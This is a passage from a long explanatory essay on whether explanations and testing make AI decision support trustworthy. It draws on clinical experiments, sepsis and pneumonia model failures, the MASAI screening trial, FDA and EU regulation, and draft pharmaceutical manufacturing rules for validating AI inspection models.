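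In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong advice about 30 percent of the time, just as often as those who saw only its answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but it apparently did so only in comparison with a list of five diseases. They suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diseases.

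The reasoning group did better partly because it got better advice, since GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its steps. After a statistical adjustment for this, the group was still more accurate than the one given only the answer (p = 0.016). The difference was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where every form of advice was right or every form was wrong, though that left fewer cases. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. In this experiment, the doctors lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice as well as by accepting errors.

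iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a less favourable result from outside medicine, in an experiment where people screened real entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. They made better decisions with AI recommendations alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often without improving their decisions, and they challenged it less when it was wrong.

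Warnings about a model's reliability may help people catch its errors more than explanations do. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of physicians who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

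The traffic light, like the note about the unusual flat, showed people where to look without explaining how the model worked. But other language models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models tend to misread the same kind of case, the light could be green when it should be red.

### Averages over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between given answers. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people without help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the advice. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage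 points, that would be a gain of less than one point.

This benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. All these figures measure overall accuracy, so explanations could have improved accuracy when the model's advice was correct and reduced it when the advice was wrong.

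A newer and much larger analysis seems more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the explanation result comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and models, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. Haag compared explained with unexplained advice, which better isolates the explanation's effect.

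Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An organisation that adds a human supervisor to a strong model may therefore make less accurate decisions. It may still want a human in charge for other reasons, such as responsibility for the decision.

Results for clinicians alone are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

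### Trust and satisfaction are different outcomes

In many studies, participants report whether they trust a system or find its explanations useful, and readers can easily mistake favorable answers for evidence of better decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give the system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on it. It measured reliance by asking participants and by counting how often they used the AI's predictions. Satisfaction differs from both, since someone can like a clear explanation and still ignore the advice.

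People's opinions of a model or its advice often don't match the effect on their decisions. In the experiment with flats, people reported more confidence in the simple visible formula but followed it no more closely. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists found all three forms of advice about equally helpful, although one improved their diagnoses far more than the others. In the chest X-ray study, the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but didn't significantly change how useful they thought the advice was.

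Surveys of trust can make explanations look more effective than they are. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations went with higher trust. In one, 70 percent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. A drop in trust can be a success when the explanation accompanies wrong advice, and some of the studies of clinicians did find such a drop.

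*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, 15 of which didn't mention explainability. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations seem most likely to help when they let a person check the answer with less work than finding it herself. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of a default in 2024. The loan officer can check the file to see whether the default is there and belongs to this customer. If the model instead attributes 40 percent of the refusal to "length of credit history", she has little to look up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to verify.

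Melanoma diagnosis may be a case where explanations are easy to check, since a specialist can look at the mole to see whether a feature named in the explanation is there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 percent with plain AI advice and 82.7 percent with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own (p = 0.013). Still, 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, against 34 who did better, and because everyone worked under both conditions, practice may have contributed to the improvement.

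Saliency maps give doctors less information they can check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding SmoothGrad saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain.

People may not most trust the explanations that are easiest to check. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a small study of cancer staging, radiologists most trusted explanations that followed clinical reasoning. They had only basic trust in another format, but it let them verify individual lesions and find local errors.

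*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research in which people questioned the AI more often when a picture and a text explanation disagreed. When both explanations were wrong in the same direction, they misled people more. A supervisor who sees two explanations might therefore benefit when they disagree, as long as she can inspect the case and doesn't just choose her favourite method, as many of the data scientists described earlier did.

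Feedback on the right answers may matter as much as the explanation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 74 experiments on people working with AI, comparing each human–AI team with the better of the human and the AI working alone. Teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations when people got explanations but never learned the right answers. When people got both, teams did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

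That pattern makes sense, because people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no experiment in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback also has to cover cases where the model fails. The people who estimated prices practised with feedback on ten typical flats, which could teach them that the formula was generally good but not that it failed on flats with too many bathrooms.

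Asking people to decide before they see a model's advice may help them notice errors, as the third experiment with flats suggests, but it could also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most when given before the doctors had formed their own view.

An organisation could also avoid persuasion by collecting the person's and the model's judgements separately and combining them with a formula. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that this made human-AI decisions more accurate. The method does not require explanations of the model's output, but it uses the person as a second predictor and does not settle who may overrule the combined result.

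### Long use, real stakes and auditors

The typical experiment in the 74-study collection lasted one session, with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. But a loan officer may use the same model for years. She might learn where it fails, or she might stop reading the explanations after the first week. Her skill at judging applications could also fade, making errors harder for her to notice even with a good explanation.

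Most of the medical experiments used written cases in which no patient could come to harm, and doctors might be more careful when the consequences are real. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' consultations. It found no sign that physicians simply adopted the chatbot's text, but the trial did not test explanations. The experiments also contained far more errors than an organisation would accept from a deployed model, with the share of wrong advice ranging from a quarter in the chest X-ray study to half in the traffic-light trial. If a model is wrong in one case out of 100, a supervisor gets little practice at spotting errors and has good reason to expect the next answer to be right.

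None of these experiments used auditors. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, an auditor can spend weeks on one model, compare hundreds of explanations and run new cases to test a suspicion. The closest evidence comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that LIME helped non-experts pick the better of two models. Their participants were judging a whole model, and explanations may be more useful for that than for judging single decisions.

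The experiments also leave out refused applicants like OQ. An applicant doesn't need to understand a model to recognise that an unpaid bill in her file isn't hers. She may be able to check in seconds a reason that a loan officer could not check at all, so explanations might help catch more errors if they went to the people they concern.

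## How does healthcare decide whether to trust an opaque model?

Few patients can check a model's reading of their own X-ray, whereas a borrower refused a loan can recognise an unpaid bill that isn't hers. Patients depend on the hospital to choose a good model. The hospital can pick one that experts can read, so that they can check whether what it has learned makes medical sense. Or it can measure how well a model works on patients, regardless of how it works internally. Each approach has exposed a fault that the other could easily have missed.

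### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the researchers still decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

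The project had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have missed the treatment that lowered it.

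Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the forecasts of low risk were right for them too. A trial might have revealed it, but only after some asthmatics had gone home and become dangerously ill.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, which could have led a network to recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

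Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data about twenty years later with an additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input. On 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the model was readable without being less accurate. The asthma effect appeared again, and the model also showed two similar effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients too. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently meaning "normal" or "not measured".

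This is good evidence for Rudin's view that people find faults in data by reading models, but they find only the faults they recognise. A doctor notices the asthma rule because she knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but she might accept a false curve that looked plausible. Correcting a curve also takes some guesswork, because the data can't show how many asthmatics would have died at home. And a model can be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They suggest sorting the terms of such models by importance, but a dangerous rule about a rare condition could be near the bottom of the list.

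### X-rays from three hospital systems

Testing exposed the fault in another model for pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital system in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, 0.885, was still below 0.931.

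The network had probably learned to tell the hospitals apart. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1 percent of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, so that this clue was useless, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

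To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The clue made the network seem much better at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but it made the network worse on the X-rays from Indiana.

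A hospital can't avoid the problem just by training a model on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a second network distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without a mistake in 6,254 images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the scanner type to help predict it.

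Rudin describes a study by Zech and colleagues as one in which a network picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, a label for the equipment. Zech and colleagues write only that a pneumonia network could learn to rate portable X-rays as riskier, since staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to move. They do not show that their own network did this.

Rudin adds that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the problem would never have gone unnoticed. But Zech and colleagues did notice it, by testing their black box elsewhere. Heat maps then helped them find part of the cause, a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty. A developer who relied on the maps might have covered the markers and wrongly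 thought the problem was solved.

### The argument for testing

People who put testing first point out that medicine has always used treatments it could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed taking out more tissue made cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers had reason to hope that high doses of beta-carotene and retinol would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements got more cancer and died more often. Roughly nine in ten drugs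 that enter development never win approval for any use, although nearly all of them had a theory behind them.

If medical theories are unreliable, a hospital takes a risk when it gives up accuracy for a model it can interpret. A less accurate model misses more diseases or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Doctors are not fully transparent either. They can give reasons for a diagnosis, but neither they nor anyone else can be sure that those reasons produced it.

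On this view, the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but the hospitals wanted to know who would die if sent home. Making a model readable doesn't solve that problem by itself, and it may tempt doctors to use the model for something it can't do. A doctor who sees risk fall as some blood value rises may decide to raise the value, even though the curve shows only that the two are correlated. The better remedy is to approve each model for a stated task, as regulators approve a drug for a stated disease, and to test it on that task in varied hospitals and then in trials against normal care.

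Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They describe how these methods can fail when a doctor has to decide about one patient. Until better methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and outside data, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

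*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a model behaves, decide more accurately and justify their decisions. Experiments with clinicians have produced mixed evidence that explanations improve accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

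### How models differ from drugs

Rudin could accept the facts about aspirin and still deny that a model is like a drug, because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on the local scanners, patients and record-keeping. She warns that new X-ray equipment alone can substantially reduce a model's accuracy.

Hidden confounding is a more serious problem. In a drug trial, patients are randomly assigned to treatment, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Most tests of models use old records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment for reasons the records may not contain. The asthma rule would pass such a test in every hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care. So accuracy on old records, even from many hospitals, is much weaker evidence than a successful drug trial.

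Defenders of testing can answer that hospitals should run trials of models and keep monitoring them afterwards. That would deal with both objections, but it is expensive, and no hospital can run a new trial every time it buys a scanner. Examining how a model works is cheaper and can reveal some problems before any patient is at risk. But even a hospital that fully understood its model couldn't tell from it how next year's patients will differ from last year's.

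### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It was a form of logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Like COMPAS, it was a black box mainly because its owner kept the formula secret.

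Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They reported an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic's own figure, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The American research institute NHLBI notes that the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays. By those figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests have since found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

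Even the better results may have been misleading. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when tested only on data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors suspected.

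If Epic had published the formula in 2018, a doctor could have seen on the first day that it included antibiotics. Hospitals used the model for three years before the Michigan test appeared, which supports Rudin's objection to secrecy. However, nobody could have worked out from the formula alone that the model would miss two thirds of the cases at Michigan.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than a regression, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new model, though harder to interpret, performed better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis,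 the new model's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90.

The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model also can't give reliable scores during a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason.

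Another weakness of the test is that staff were receiving the alerts at the time. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders, which would help it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which is somewhat reassuring. The study did not test whether the model saved lives.

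Validating a model protects patients only if someone does it and the hospital acts on the result. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model, but more than 100 still used the old one. Epic told the journalist Vaidya that it advises customers to validate and customise such tools locally. Many hospitals evidently did neither, or kept the old model regardless.

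### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) came closer to testing a black box the way drugs are tested. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

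The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due. A better screening method should result in fewer of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases).

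The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. They narrowly did, since the interval extends to an increase of 18 percent. The trial therefore shows that the AI method is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, and it may be better. The researchers acknowledge in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that they did not design the trial to prove superiority. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

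Breast cancer screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly received a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI method found 29 percent more cancers at screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. A country short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the method for the saved work alone, and many Swedish regions have started using it.

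Nobody had to understand the software's calculations to get these results. But radiologists could see the marked areas and judge whether they looked like cancer, so the trial supports using a black box alongside human readers but not in place of them. The trial also covered only one country and one round of screening, as AJMC points out. It did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill.

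A successful trial can also go out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Both gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers. Because the top score determines who gets a second radiologist, a clinic that installs version 2.1 and keeps the same reading rule is using a system that the trial did not test, even though the update looks like an improvement.

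### The FDA's independent review test

American law gives companies an incentive to let doctors check a model's reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images, like the one used in MASAI, cannot qualify.

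In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that for doctors to be able to review the basis for software's advice, the company should describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, algorithm logic, underlying data and validation results. The doctor should also be told about missing or unusual patient information that affects the recommendation. A points score with published sources can easily meet this standard. A black box with good documentation might also meet it, since the doctor has to be able to review the basis for the advice, not recompute it, but the company would find this harder to show. Urgent decisions leave no time for review, and the FDA gave a sepsis alarm as an example of software it regulates.

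The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, keeping the independent review test but relaxing another condition. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify, because the FDA thought a doctor would defer too readily to a single recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

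The old preference for lists may not have protected patients. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw one. The larger worry is that the exemption requires that doctors be able to review the advice but not that they actually review it, which patients' safety depends on. As more software qualifies, more of it will reach hospitals without the FDA looking at any evidence that it works.

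### What approved devices disclose

Software that goes through FDA review has not necessarily been tested in a trial like MASAI. Most AI devices reach the American market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a clinical trial.

Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices. About 56 percent of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24 percent stated that none had been done. Only 12 devices had a randomised study. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on how many of 17 points they covered, such as the source of the training data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3, and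 more than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance. Scores had risen by only about 0.9 points since the FDA and its partners issued good-practice principles in 2021.

Both studies counted what companies made public. The FDA may have seen much more, so a device whose public summary has little detail may still have been tested. But a hospital that has only the summary often can't find out whether the device works on patients like its own, which it should know according to the argument for testing.

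### Models inside health records

A separate federal rule covers predictive models that come with electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each model they supply. These include the model's purpose, uses to avoid, the make-up of the training data, and how the developer checked validity and fairness. Some entries cover tests on outside data, but a developer that has no such test may say so. A hospital could use this information to compare two sepsis alarms before choosing one, but it would not learn why either alarm had gone off for a particular patient.

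In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping these "model cards" as part of a broader plan to reduce requirements for certified record systems. The proposal would save developers work, but each hospital would have to negotiate for the information in its contract, which is easier for a large university hospital than for a small rural one. The small hospital also has fewer staff to test a model itself, so it probably needs the developer's information more.

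### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, relies mainly on testing and does not require a model that doctors can interpret. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, and to the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before sale. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and keep collecting evidence once hospitals are using the product.

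Under the EU's AI Act, medical AI that needs a notified body's approval counts as high-risk, so the Act's rules on interpretable output and human oversight are due to apply to it from 2 August 2028. But in December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. European hospitals would then rely almost entirely on the manufacturer's clinical evidence and the notified body's judgement of it.

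### Staged review in Utah

A pilot in Utah relies on staged physician review rather than a readable model or a randomised trial. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how the oversight loosens. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

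The short list probably does more for safety than the review, because it limits the harm that any mistake can do. A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients with none, that upper bound falls to about 0.6 percent, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for a drug that can kill.

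The stages also protect patients differently. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it, provided she doesn't simply accept the system's choice, as many physicians did with wrong advice in experiments. In the later stages, she can only discover the mistake afterwards. Reviewing a weekly sample of prescriptions should reveal a fault that affects many patients, but it could miss one that affects only a few, such as people with an unusual allergy. The review also shows only whether a prescription was reasonable, so someone has to follow up with patients to learn whether their skin improved.

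## What do factories have to show when a model makes the decision?

A factory can often find out whether its model was right much sooner than a hospital can. The physicians who review Nolla's acne prescriptions would have to wait weeks to learn whether a cream worked, but a worker who doubts a camera's result can inspect the tablet for a crack right away. Testing therefore provides stronger evidence in manufacturing than in medicine. It still has limits because some tests destroy the product. A factory has to open vials to check them for bacteria, so it tests a few from each batch and infers the condition of the rest.

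Factory models also use different inputs from lending models, mostly camera images, vibrations and temperature curves. Rudin's case for interpretable models is weaker for these inputs than for tables of data.

Several people want an account of a factory's model, though none of them is an applicant waiting for a reason. A government inspector wants evidence that the factory had its process under control when it made a batch. An engineer wants to know why so many tablets have cracked this week, and a heat map that correctly marks every crack won't show her that the tablet press is worn. A worker beside a robot wants to know whether it will stop if she steps in front of it.

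### The EU's draft rules for medicines

Medicines factories in the EU follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors check that they do. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new part of these guidelines. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a six-page draft about AI models that learn from data. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the annex would matter well beyond Europe, because factories elsewhere have to meet EU standards if they export to the EU.

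Suppose a factory photographs every tablet and uses a neural network to accept or reject it. Most of the draft's ten clauses would affect this system.

Under Clause 1, the draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, so they don't change during use, and deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, factories should not use generative AI or large language models for critical work.

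These conditions don't require anyone to understand the model, since even a neural network with fifty million weights is static once its developers stop training it. They keep the test results relevant, because the network that checks tablets in March is the same one the factory tested in January. They also mean that if a cracked tablet reaches a pharmacy and the factory still has its photograph, an investigator can run the photograph through the network again and get the same verdict.

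Clause 2 requires the factory to have and review the documentation, even if a supplier built the model. A supplier could therefore sell the factory a model too complicated to follow, but would struggle to sell one whose training and testing it kept secret. American bank regulators are more lenient and accept that a vendor may withhold its data and method.

Under clause 3, an expert in the process describes what the model is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The factory should divide these inputs into subgroups where that makes sense, for instance by type of defect, site or equipment.

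Clause 4 requires the factory to set its pass marks before testing begins. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how well its human inspectors perform. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured this. The factory could find out by slipping 300 cracked tablets onto the line. If the inspectors missed 45, their miss rate would be 15 percent, give or take 4 points. Matching that rate would be a very low standard for the network, and the factory could set a higher one.

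Under clauses 5 to 7, the test data must represent the full range of real use, and the labels must be very reliable, for example because several experts checked them independently. The factory must justify leaving out any data, and the draft discourages test data made by generative AI. If the factory splits one pool of data into training and test sets, the developers must never have had access to the test set. Anyone who might have seen it can work on training the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The factory must write the test plan before testing, investigate any failure, and keep the test data afterwards, along with the physical tablets where relevant.

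The factory must also record how many times it has used the test data. Without that record, it could easily cheat by repeating the test until a bad network passed. A bad network with a 5 percent chance of passing one test has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten, if each test uses fresh tablets. An inspector who saw only the successful test would not know about the other nine.

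### How many cracked tablets?

The draft doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a sample size. It requires enough test data in every subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence", and leaves the factory to decide what that means. Suppose the factory wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its network misses fewer than 1 percent of cracked tablets. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of catching all of n cracked tablets would be 0.99ⁿ. The factory needs this chance to be 5 percent or less, so

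n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The factory therefore needs 299 cracked tablets, and the network has to catch every one. If the network were allowed one miss, the factory would need 473 cracked tablets, and if it were allowed two, 628. The factory also has to test good tablets, since a network that rejected everything would catch every crack.

A good network can easily fail this test. One that misses 1 cracked tablet in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 will still fail about a quarter of the time. A sensible factory would test the network on more cracked tablets and allow a few misses.

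The 299 tablets are also evidence only about cracks. The network might catch every crack and miss half the stains. With six types of defect, the factory needs 6 × 299 = 1,794 defective tablets, and if it treats two camera stations as separate subgroups, it needs 3,588. Each case must be a different tablet. Photographing 30 tablets ten times each would not count as 300 cases, because a network that misses a crack in one photograph will probably miss it in the other nine.

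Finding so many defects can be the hardest part. If one tablet in 10,000 has a crack, the factory must inspect about 3 million tablets to find 299 cracked ones. It also needs other cracked tablets for training, because the draft generally doesn't allow training and testing on the same objects. The factory could crack some tablets on purpose, but these may not look like the ones the press cracks. So a factory that produces very few defects may have trouble proving that its network works.

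### What a heat map adds

Clause 8, on explanation, requires the factory to record during testing which features of the data contributed to a decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone must then check that those features are relevant before the factory approves the test results.

If the network has caught all 299 cracked tablets, a heat map may still show that the test was flawed, though it can't make the result more certain. For example, the staff may have photographed the cracked tablets in a blue tray and the good ones on a white belt. The network could then get a perfect score by recognising the tray, much as the pneumonia network could do well by recognising the hospital. If the heat maps highlight the tray, the reviewer will know that something is wrong.

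A heat map that highlights the tablet offers limited reassurance, because some kinds of map outline the object whatever the network has learned. A more direct check is to swap the backgrounds by photographing 50 good tablets in the blue tray and 50 cracked ones on the belt. If the verdicts depend on the tray, the network is useless, and the test shows this without relying on an explanation method. The heat map is useful mainly for suggesting which swap to try.

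Reviewing all 1,794 maps at ten seconds each would also take about five hours, and few people could concentrate for that long. The draft lets the factory adapt the review to the risk, so the reviewer might look only at errors and low-confidence verdicts. But a network that recognises the tray will give correct, high-confidence verdicts in the test, so she also needs to look at a random sample of its correct verdicts.

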